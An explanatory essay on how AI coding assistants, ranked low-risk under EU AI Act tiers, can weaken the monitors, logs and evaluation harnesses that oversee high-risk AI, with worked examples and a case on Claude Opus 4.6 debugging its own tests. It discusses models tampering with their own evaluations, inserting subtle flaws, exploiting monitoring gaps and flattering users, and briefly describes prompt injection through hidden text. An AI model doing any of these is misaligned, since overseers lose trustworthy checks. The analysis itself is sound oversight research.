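# How low-risk AI coding tools affect the oversight of high-risk AI systems

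## How risk tiers classify AI uses, and how one use affects another

A risk tier is a category that a law or company policy assigns to an AI system, with higher tiers carrying more duties. European law puts a program that ranks job applicants in a high tier, so its maker will have to test it, document it and make sure that people can oversee it. A spam filter is near the bottom, and its maker has almost no duties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems using statistical methods, describes sorting systems by risk as the dominant approach to AI governance worldwide and traces it to the principle that obligations should be proportionate to potential harm.

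Coding assistants, which are AI systems that write or change software at a person's request, usually rank low, as do coding agents, which are assistants that carry out many steps by themselves. This seems right given their direct effects, since writing code injures nobody by itself. But engineers also use these tools to write the software that tests, monitors and trains AI systems in the high tiers. If that software goes wrong, a dangerous system may pass a test it should have failed, or misbehave without anyone getting an alert. A change in one system's safety caused by the use of another system upstream of it is called a downstream effect, or second-order effect.

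### Tiers by purpose and tiers by capability

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, is the best-known framework that sorts AI into tiers by purpose. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* describes four levels. The Act bans practices in the top level, such as social scoring. The high-risk level covers software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, along with AI safety components in transport and surgery. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems have no binding duties. Most AI is at the lower end. *Risk levels*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions, customer-service chatbots and computer games as examples. A low-risk use is therefore one that a framework subjects to few or no duties, while a high-risk system is one that it subjects to heavy duties. Under the Act, a system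 is high-risk if it meets the tests of Article 6.

An AI system's risk tier depends on the purpose its provider intends. CEE Legal Matters, in *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, points out that this idea comes from product-safety law and fits badly with general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose. Coding assistants raise the same difficulty, because the same assistant may help with both a card game and a hospital's alarm system.

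The companies that build the most capable models sort them by what they can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it could open up new pathways, which requires safeguards during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The thresholds may change, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,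 2026).

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI recounts how the AI company Anthropic first paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, and how company frameworks of this type became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The EU's AI Act now uses two kinds of tier, regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2026). According to *Bounding the Black Box*, the heaviest duties for models apply to those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

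A coding assistant can therefore be a low-risk use of a model in a high capability tier. The tier's safeguards offer less protection than they seem to, because they address severe harms such as large cyberattacks and do little to establish whether the model wrote a logging script correctly.

### Why the tiers judge one system at a time

A risk tier based on purpose applies to one system in one intended use, while a tier based on capability applies to one model. Neither starts from the connections between systems, for defensible reasons.

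The most obvious reason to regulate minimal-risk systems lightly is the burden that rules impose. The drafters of the EU AI Act wanted rules that match "the intensity and scope of the risks", according to *Recital 26* on the European Commission's site. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, reconstruct the reasoning in two steps. Lawmakers first weigh the harm a system could do against its legitimate purpose. They then weigh how much a rule would reduce the risk against the burden it would place on providers, deployers and regulators. For minimal-risk systems, the burden outweighs the benefit, so lawmakers accept the remaining risk. This seems reasonable for a computer game, but the reasoning holds only if lawmakers count all the harm, and harm that passes through someone else's system is easy to leave out. Providers also have little reason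 to look for it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who choose their own way of measuring risk end up with a lower classification than their systems deserve.

The other reason is that someone must be responsible for each duty. The Act's main duty-holder is the provider, which *Article 3* in the European Commission's text of the Act defines as the person or body that develops a system. Each system has one provider and one file of documents that the regulator can request. If duties depended on a system's effects instead, the maker of a coding assistant would have to answer for everything its customers built, most of which it will never see.

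Defenders of risk tiers have a good reply to the worry about downstream effects. The company behind a high-risk system is responsible for testing and monitoring it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. This puts the duty where the danger is, so they see no need to regulate the coding assistant. Their reply depends on whether the company can tell when its own tests and monitors have stopped working.

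Hugo Roger Paz, a researcher at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, doubts that risk tiers are adequate. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that a model ranked as low-risk in isolation may still produce high-risk outcomes once somebody builds it into a larger decision pipeline. In a second paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), Paz adds that a limited-risk system that feeds several high-risk pipelines may matter more than a high-risk system that operates alone. Paz thinks finer categories would not help, because risk arises from how systems interact and is not a fixed property of any one system. The argument gives a reason to examine connections between systems, but it does not show how often those connections cause harm, since the data behind the second paper concern students dropping out of engineering degrees and Paz applies the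 lessons to AI by analogy.

One part's risk tier can apply to the parts connected to it, at least on a small scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own AI agents, gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it, on the grounds that agents working together can spread the effects of a high-risk agent to a low-risk one. As worded, the rule covers only agents within one system, so it excludes a coding assistant that wrote a monitor and has had nothing to do with it since. Extending the rule to every tool ever used on a high-risk system would bring in text editors and spreadsheets too, and the burden of oversight would hardly be proportionate to the risk.

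Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a different kind of partial exception. It sets a threshold for AI systems that AI companies rely on so heavily that the systems could tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about their successors' safety. The threshold addresses sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe, which is far more serious than an ordinary bug.

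### The software between the tiers

Oversight means the testing, monitoring and human review that people use to find out what a system does and correct it. Much of this is done with software, and three kinds of software matter most here.

- An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model through tests and computes its score. Example: a program that gives a model 500 programming problems, runs each answer and reports the share that work.
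- Monitoring code is software that watches a running system and raises alerts. Example: a script that searches a chatbot's conversations for requests about making weapons and sends them to a reviewer.
- A training pipeline is the chain of software that prepares data, trains a model and computes its rewards. Example: a set of programs that removes duplicate texts, trains a model on the rest and then awards a point for each correct answer in arithmetic.

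Much of this software is not AI. Under the European Commission's text of Article 3, an AI system infers from its input how to generate its outputs. A script that copies records by fixed rules does not infer anything, so it has no risk tier. A low-risk AI tool can therefore affect a high-risk system through unclassified software that the system depends on.

Under capability tiers, the harness also affects which tier a model is placed in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes a suite of automated evaluations that each covered model goes through before deployment, with score levels that signal a possible move into a new tier. OpenAI also weighs evidence from human experts and outside testers, so one broken harness would not necessarily determine the tier. But a wrongly low score could still lead people to think that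 they didn't need to investigate further.

### Three routes from an upstream tool to a weaker check

The simplest way a low-risk coding assistant can affect a high-risk system is by making an unintentional mistake that gets through review. It might write a test harness that counts a blank answer as correct, or a filter that discards any record with an unfamiliar date format. Human programmers make such mistakes too. Assessing the AI's effect requires measuring how often its code contains them, how much code it writes, and how closely people read that code.

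An outsider can also exploit the tool's access. Coding agents often hold passwords and have permission to change code, and they read text written by strangers, such as bug reports and web pages. Someone who hides instructions in that text may get an agent to follow them, and so gain use of whatever the agent can access. This can happen even if the agent's own code has no flaws, because the weakness comes from what the agent is allowed to read and do.

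The model may also have a tendency that biases the result without any plan on its part. It might write gentler tests for models that resemble it, or describe test results in the way its user hopes to hear. OpenAI's framework includes a stronger version of this in the second of its three tiers for loss of control, which covers models that can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review, and can exploit gaps in monitoring if they have an incentive to. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and they describe what a model could do without providing evidence that one has done it. Such evidence would be hard to get from a single incident, because a flaw caused by a model's tendency can look identical to a plain error. An investigator would need many samples of the model's work, and other work to compare them against.

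### A worked example

This example and its numbers are hypothetical. A monitor reads the logs of a high-risk system in which 1,000 harmful events occur each year. The monitor catches 95% of them, so reviewers learn of 950 and miss 50. An engineer then asks a coding assistant to make the logging code run faster. The new version runs faster but drops 10% of the records without showing an error message.

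If harmful events are spread evenly through the logs, 900 of them still reach the monitor, which catches 95%, or 855. The 45 it fails to flag and the 100 that never reach it add up to 145 misses, almost triple the earlier number. The monitor itself works as well as before, so a team that tests it on sample records will get 95% again. The number of alerts has fallen by a tenth, which a manager could easily take for good news.

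If a monitor has a catch rate *c* for *N* harmful events, losing a share *d* of the logs adds *N* × *c* × *d* misses, here 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 95. The same fault adds more misses for a good monitor than for a poor one, because the good monitor would have caught more of the harmful events in the lost logs. This calculation optimistically assumes that harmful events are spread evenly across the logs. Suppose instead that the logging code mostly drops records from long sessions, and that the lost records contain 30% of the harmful events. The monitor then catches 665 and misses 335.

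The assistant's own risk assessment will list no harm, because the assistant edited one file at an employee's request, made no decisions about any person, and gave nobody dangerous information. The 95 extra misses were made by a different system, and the people responsible for that system still have a test result of 95% on file.

Teams also tend to share logging code. If 20 monitors use it, each watching a separate set of 1,000 harmful events a year, the one change raises the total number of missed events from 1,000 to 2,900 a year. Adding a second monitor to the same system doesn't help much. Two monitors that each catch 95% of events, with independent errors, would together miss only 2 or 3 events in 1,000 without the shared fault. With it, they miss about 102, because neither can flag a record that does not exist.

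A careful team might well catch this fault by counting the records before and after the change. A 1% loss would be harder to spot and would still add 9 or 10 misses per monitor. Real oversight plans depend on complete logs. Anthropic, for example, intends to gather logs of all critical AI-development activity in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour.

This kind of arithmetic cannot show that such failures happen, or that AI has caused any of them. That takes real incidents and measurements, and each has to be checked to see whether AI-written code caused the fault, or whether the fault had another cause and spread in a way that one in AI-written code also could. The question for the tiers is whether rules that judge one system at a time lead anyone to notice when a low-risk tool has weakened the checks on a high-risk one.

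## A coding assistant under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and ranks them for recruiters. One of its engineers asks a general-purpose coding assistant to write the logging and alert code. The logging code records each application, its score and what the recruiter did next. The alert code checks those records every week and emails a compliance officer if women reach the shortlist much less often than men. Neither piece of code contains an AI model. The questions are which rules of the EU AI Act apply to the assistant, which apply to the code, and whether any of them would lead someone to discover a fault in the code.

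The ranking software is clearly high-risk, but the assistant is harder to classify. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and ranks the candidates. The ranking software is high-risk even though recruiters can override its ranking, because the scores are still a primary input to their decisions.

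### When the rules apply

Providers of hiring software do not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The duties for Annex III systems, including hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

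If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the starting date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore start selling hiring software with faulty logs to private employers in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Even a small repair to the logging code might not count as a significant change.

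The Commission's guidelines are also unfinished. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. In September, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), still presented them as a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final version was planned for the end of 2026. Even that version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), the law firm Freshfields nevertheless expects the guidelines to shape what companies do and what supervisors expect of them.

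### Whether AI-written code is an AI system

The coding assistant is an AI system, but the alert code it wrote is not, because that code follows fixed rules and only compares two percentages. Who wrote the code does not matter, because the Act's definition describes how software works when it runs. According to the European Commission's draft, even software that makes automated decisions can fall outside the Act if it does not meet the definition.

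The answer would change if the engineer had used a language model to identify anything suspicious in the records. The alert would then be an AI system and would need its own classification.

The logging and alert code is ordinary, but it becomes part of the ranking software, which the Act requires to keep logs because it is a high-risk system. A fault in the code can therefore make the ranking software unlawful.

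### The assistant's intended purpose

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. For an assistant sold for writing software, that purpose is writing software, which Annex III does not list. Article 2 covers providers who place systems on the EU market even if they are based outside the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

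General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because many of them will also rank CVs, a high-risk use, if a user asks. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising promotes them.

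According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), someone who uses a tool like Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense by deciding what to do with it. If that use is high-risk, the user may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the software industry's trade association BSA objects that the Commission's draft replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability, because no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable use of a general-purpose system. This overstates the requirement, since the draft calls for clear and consistent limits in the provider's materials, not technical prevention of every use. But BSA has a point about the words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", which do describe what a system can do.

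The dispute matters less to the hiring example than it might seem. If the broad reading made the assistant high-risk, it would be because somebody might use it to rank applicants. Its maker would then have to show that it ranks people accurately and fairly, which would not test whether it writes logging code that keeps every record.

### Safety components

An AI system is also high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. The listed laws include those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

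The 2026 amendment makes it easier to tell whether a monitor is legally a safety component. Article 3(14) defines a safety component as one that either fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component fulfils a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety.

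The amendment also added two rules to Article 6. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its maker intended. The European Parliament and Council wanted to prevent more systems from being classified as high-risk under the old definition than their risks justified.

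The European Commission interpreted the definition in much the same way in its draft, published before the amendment. The draft gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Improving efficiency is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the bill.

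The draft also counts supervising another safety system as a safety function. An AI system that checks whether a gas shut-off works can therefore be a safety component even though it never shuts off the gas itself. This gives the Act a limited way to account for downstream effects.

It doesn't help with the hiring alert, because hiring software is not one of the regulated products. A second reason is that the alert exists to catch discrimination, while the definition covers harm to health, safety and property. The draft's chapter on critical infrastructure explicitly states that components designed solely to prevent infringements of rights are not safety components.

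The coding assistant is even further from the definition of a safety component, which has to be part of a product or intended as part of one. The assistant is a tool used to make a part. It would fall outside the definition even if it wrote the control code for a gas boiler. Safety standards in aviation and car making, however, do grade development tools by the harm their errors could cause.

### The hiring category and its exemptions

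That leaves Article 6(2), which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. One of these uses is recruitment, which the European Commission's draft interprets broadly to include targeted job advertisements, searches for candidates on social media and some checks on people who have provisionally got the job. The draft does not include writing software for a company that does these things.

Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. A provider can claim an exemption if its system does one of four kinds of task, which the draft illustrates with examples:

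- A narrow procedural task. Example: booking interviews at times that suit the recruiter and the applicant.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already completed. Example: flagging contradictions in a finished document.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. Example: checking anonymised hiring records for bias.
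- A preparatory task for an assessment. Example: organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search.

A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or likely behaviour.

The exemption for preparatory tasks covers systems that index, search or link material for a particular kind of assessment and have very little effect on the result. Writing logging code does not qualify just because it happens before anyone assesses an applicant. The assistant does not need an exemption anyway, because it was never in the hiring category.

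A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. The maker of a coding assistant has no such duty because the assistant is outside the category. A regulator can therefore use the database to look up the tool that books the interviews, but not the coding assistant that wrote the bias alert.

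The exemption for detecting patterns can also cover oversight tools. In the draft's example, an AI system that looks for bias in a company's past hiring decisions is exempt because it works only on anonymised records of completed decisions and has no influence on current applicants. This reasoning addresses the risk that the AI will treat an applicant unfairly, but not the risk that it will wrongly find no bias and the company may leave an unfair process in place for years. An oversight tool can therefore be classed as low-risk because it makes no decisions, even though its main effect is on whether people correct the decisions that others make.

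### AI systems that work together

The draft's passages on complex systems come closest to addressing downstream effects. If several AI systems work together, and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a ranking tool into small modules that each look harmless. The modules lose any exemptions they might have had alone. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

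Some systems connected to a high-risk system are not classified as high-risk. Freshfields describes this as a limited exception for genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The assistant in the example very probably stays outside too. Its maker put it into service independently, it finished its work before anyone applied for a job, and its output was code that plays no part in scoring anybody. The case would be different if a coding agent remained connected to the ranking software and, for example, rewrote the filtering rules every night in response to recruiters' complaints. Its changes would affect who reaches the shortlist, and a regulator could reasonably treat the agent and the ranking software as a single high-risk system.

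Suppose the agent rewrites only the alert rules. It never changes an applicant's score, but it helps determine whether anyone finds out that the scores are unfair. The draft does not clearly settle this case, because its test is whether the systems materially influence an individual decision, while logs and alerts mostly influence what people learn about thousands of decisions. If they work badly, the provider may fail to fix the ranking software and many applicants may suffer, but the alerts will not have influenced any one applicant's case in the way the draft describes.

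BSA thinks the draft already goes too far. It mainly objects that a company could make a low-risk system, have no say in how it is used, and still take on high-risk duties because a customer built the system into something else. It also calls the tests unworkable, saying that "material influence", for example, has no reliable boundary and could extend to an entire business process. BSA represents companies that would bear the cost, but its criticism of the wording is fair, because one could argue equally well that the night-time agent contributes to a high-risk purpose or that it only watches.

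### The hiring provider's duties

The assistant is a low-risk use under nearly every reading of the Act. The Act could still address a fault in the code the assistant writes through the duties of the company that sells the ranking software. Several of those duties apply to the logs and alerts.

| Article | What the provider must do | How it applies to the example |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test the system | The provider should consider whether biased rankings could go unnoticed |
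| 12, record-keeping | Build the system to record automatically the events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Logs that leave out a group of applicants may breach the article |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor it and notice anomalies | The compliance officer relies on the alert to do this |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | A fault in the logging code is a fault within the system |
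| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, quality control and testing | The procedures should cover AI-written code along with everything else |

These duties have no exception for code that came from an AI tool. The provider cannot excuse incomplete logs by saying that an assistant wrote the logging code. The 2026 amendment did not change the text of Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15, although it lets more companies scale their quality management to their size. It also lets providers meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 in some cases by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

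The technical documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system may record the assistant's involvement. Under Annex IV, the documentation must describe the steps of development, including, "where relevant", any third-party tools and how the provider used them. A cautious provider would list a coding assistant that wrote its monitoring software, but another might consider the assistant similar to a text editor and leave it out.

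These articles assign responsibility clearly but give little detail about how to meet their requirements. Article 12 requires logging but does not specify how a provider should prove that the logs are complete. Article 9 requires testing against metrics the provider has defined in advance, so a provider that measures only the quality of the rankings can run many tests without checking the alert. The technical standards, whose delay was one reason for the postponement, may provide more detail.

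### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies AI systems, models, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated in" that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

Article 25 may cover the coding assistant, depending on how "used" is read. A narrow reading covers only suppliers' tools that operate inside the ranking software, which the assistant doesn't, while a broader one includes tools that the provider uses in development. The Act's recital 88 gives the broader reading some support because it mentions suppliers whose tools help with training, testing and evaluating models. But it also refers to tools that providers incorporate into their systems, so the question remains open. The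 European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle it.

The answer matters more to providers since the European Parliament and Council amended the Act. Breaches of Article 25(4) can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 25(4) does not apply to suppliers who make tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the engineer ran an open-source coding agent on a commercial model, the agent's developers would not have to make an agreement, but the company supplying the model might. The exception is sensible because volunteers who publish a logging library cannot negotiate with every company that downloads it. However, it also exempts the suppliers of software that many monitoring systems depend on.

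If the article does cover the assistant, its maker could tell the hiring company about known weaknesses, such as a tendency to leave out error handling, and provide test results. It could not warn the company about the fault in this script, which it has probably never seen. An agreement of this kind would help a careful provider decide how closely to review AI-written code, but the provider would still have to review it.

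Article 25(2) creates a similar duty to help when somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. The duty doesn't arise in the example because the engineer used the assistant for its ordinary purpose and it remained a coding assistant.

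### Research and the largest models

Article 2 exempts AI systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. This does not cover a commercial coding assistant, even if most of its customers are researchers. A second exemption covers research, testing and development on an AI system before it goes on the market. The hiring company can therefore build and test its software without meeting the high-risk duties, though this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Once the company sells the software, the software has to comply, including any logging code the assistant wrote during the exempt period.

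The remaining possibility is to regulate the model inside the assistant. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The Act's definition of systemic risk probably doesn't cover a popular model that makes the same subtle mistake in the logging code of thousands of companies. The definition includes harms to fundamental rights and to society that can spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the many products that companies build with it, and the mistake might well fit that part. But the risk also has to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and a common programming mistake hardly is. The code of practice that most leading developers follow concentrates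 on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could follow the code carefully without ever measuring how often its model writes incomplete logs.

The Act does account for indirect harm in its definition of a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If faulty logs allowed discrimination to continue, the provider of the ranking software might have to report it. But a provider can report only the incidents it knows about, and faulty logs make incidents harder to notice.

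### Criticism of the categories

Two of the criticisms of risk tiers apply to this result. Paz objects to classifying systems one by one. The draft's treatment of complex systems partly addresses this objection by classifying an arrangement of AI systems as a whole, but it covers only systems that jointly influence a decision about someone. It leaves out the connection in the hiring example, in which an AI tool writes non-AI code, the code produces records, and people use the records to judge another AI system. Paz is worried about cases like this, where no single step looks dangerous.

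In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, supports regulation based on risk but argues that the Act doesn't consistently provide it. In his view, the Act relies too much on broad, predefined categories and too little on case-by-case assessment, empirical evidence and the weighing of risks against benefits.

The hiring example supports Ebers's point about predefined categories. The Commission may add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, which do not include software development. To add "writing the monitoring code of a high-risk system", the Commission would have to fit that use into employment, policing or another listed area. Adding a new area would require new legislation.

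Case-by-case assessment might not do better, however. Someone would have to assess each use of a coding assistant, and a large company may have thousands a day. Most would be harmless, and the engineer in the example would probably have described the task as "make the logging work". The predefined categories at least tell companies in advance which rules apply. Paz and Ebers also have somewhat different priorities, since Paz wants regulators to look at more connections and Ebers is at least as concerned about rules that burden harmless systems.

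### A fault that the provider cannot see

The best defence of the Act is still that the company selling the ranking software is responsible for its logs and alerts, whoever wrote them. BSA argues similarly that regulators and users are better off with a single, identifiable provider. The provider also knows far more than the assistant's maker about what the logs are for.

To test this defence, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through the ranking software. Before scoring anyone, the software rejects applicants with long employment gaps, which removes 50 men and 300 women. It then scores the remaining 950 men and 700 women and shortlists 20% of each group, or 190 men and 140 women. Overall, 19% of the male applicants and 14% of the female applicants are shortlisted, so the women's rate is about 74% of the men's.

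The company has set its alert to go off if that figure falls below 80%, so the compliance officer should get an email. But the assistant wrote the logging code to save a record only when an applicant receives a score, so the logs omit the 350 people whom the software rejected before scoring. According to the logs, 190 of 950 men and 140 of 700 women reached the shortlist, a rate of 20% for each group. The alert therefore calculates the women's rate as 100% of the men's and sends no email.

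As with the monitor that lost a tenth of its logs, tests on sample records would not reveal the fault. A reviewer may also find nothing wrong with the logging code, because saving a record along with the score is natural. A human programmer could easily have made the same choice. If an anti-discrimination authority later asks for the company's documentation, as the amended Act allows, it may receive logs that appear to show equal treatment.

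The company is legally responsible throughout, which gives it a reason to look for faults. That reason is weaker if a fault also hides the evidence that would lead to a penalty. Rejected applicants might complain, but few will know how other applicants fared.

Someone who thought to check could easily find this fault by counting, since the company received 2,000 applications and has only 1,650 records. Counting would miss other faults. If the code sometimes saved a recruiter's decision under the wrong applicant's name, every total would still be correct. To find that fault, somebody would have to follow individual applications through the system and compare them with the logs.

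Putting the assistant in a higher risk tier would probably not have prevented any of this. Its maker could have tested it on thousands of programming tasks without learning that this company rejects some applicants before scoring them. The engineer knew, or could have found out, and the company was in a much better position to check. The Act's defenders are therefore right that the company should be responsible. Their argument is weaker on whether the company will notice such a problem, because the Act requires logs and oversight but does not clearly require an independent check that they work. The delayed technical standards could add one, for example by requiring providers to compare a sample of real applications with the system's records of them.

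## Claude Opus 4.6 and the software used to test it

In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing that same model, whereas the hiring company in the last example used somebody else's coding assistant. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and briefly described the practice in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model before release.

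According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff used Opus 4.6 extensively through Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that this risked letting a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, influence the software meant to measure its capabilities.

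The company thought the risk was not significant in this case because it believed that models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for tasks that affect the integrity of an evaluation. It was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

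Anthropic did not list the model's changes, name the evaluations they affected, or report that any change broke a test. The case shows that a leading developer relied on its model in this way, but it gives no example of AI-written code weakening a test.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate interference. A model with no hidden goals can still write a script that counts a test as failed because the computer running it was slow. If the test measures a dangerous ability, that bug makes the model being tested look safer than it is. Evidence about a model's goals does not help estimate how often such bugs occur.

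The software around a model can change its score substantially even when that software works correctly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with one agent program and 64.7% with another. That 7.2-point gap is larger than the 5.6-point gap between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the same test. A mistaken change to this software could therefore hide an improvement as large as the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

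### How Anthropic's tiers classified the model

At the time, Anthropic called its capability tiers AI Safety Levels, and it released Opus 4.6 under level 3. The next threshold for research ability, AI R&D-4, required the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic called this a very high threshold, because a model that can do most of that researcher's short tasks may still be unable to manage a long project.

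Anthropic used benchmark tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that fails tasks much easier than a researcher's job cannot do that job, but a model that passes them may or may not be able to. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set for ruling the threshold out, so the benchmarks could no longer show that the model was below it. On one task, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its usual performance when staff gave it an experimental scaffold (a set of tools and instructions through which a model works). Anthropic conceded that models with very good scaffolds might be close to the threshold.

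Anthropic relied instead on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role, even with the scaffold improvements they expected soon. The company concluded that the model was below AI R&D-4.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined it in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed in March 2026. Three of the 16 employees had at first said the model was likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools, and two had said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could also have pressured them.

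Even if the result of 0 out of 16 were undisputed, a sizable minority of technical staff could still think the model could do the job. If 17% of all technical staff thought so, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

The survey's one advantage was that employees based their impressions on working with the model, not on results from the evaluation software that the model had helped repair. Anthropic's final judgement about research ability therefore depended less on that software than it might seem, but only because the benchmarks had become too easy.

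Anthropic then applied most of the higher tier's safeguards anyway. AI R&D-4 required level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report meeting that standard for every more capable model, so that its compliance would not depend on difficult judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

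### Test code and the researcher threshold

The AI R&D-4 threshold concerned a researcher's whole job, and debugging a test harness is a small part of that job. A model can be far below the threshold and still change the code that computes its own scores. Opus 4.6 worked on the evaluation software without crossing the threshold, which was never likely to apply to this use.

Staff used the model to repair its own evaluations before the company had finished evaluating it, so they could not yet know its tier. Any safeguards that depended on the tier came too late to protect those evaluations.

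A defender of the threshold could reply that it concerns a much worse danger than a faulty script. To tamper with its evaluations undetected, a model would probably have to understand many tests, change them consistently and hide its purpose from the people reading its code. A model that cannot sustain a researcher's long projects would struggle to do this. Anthropic argued similarly in the sabotage report that Opus 4.6 had a limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans. METR agreed with this claim but found significant gaps in the supporting analysis.

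This reply addresses sabotage reasonably well but accidents poorly. A less capable model tends to make more programming mistakes, yet it counts as safer under a capability threshold.

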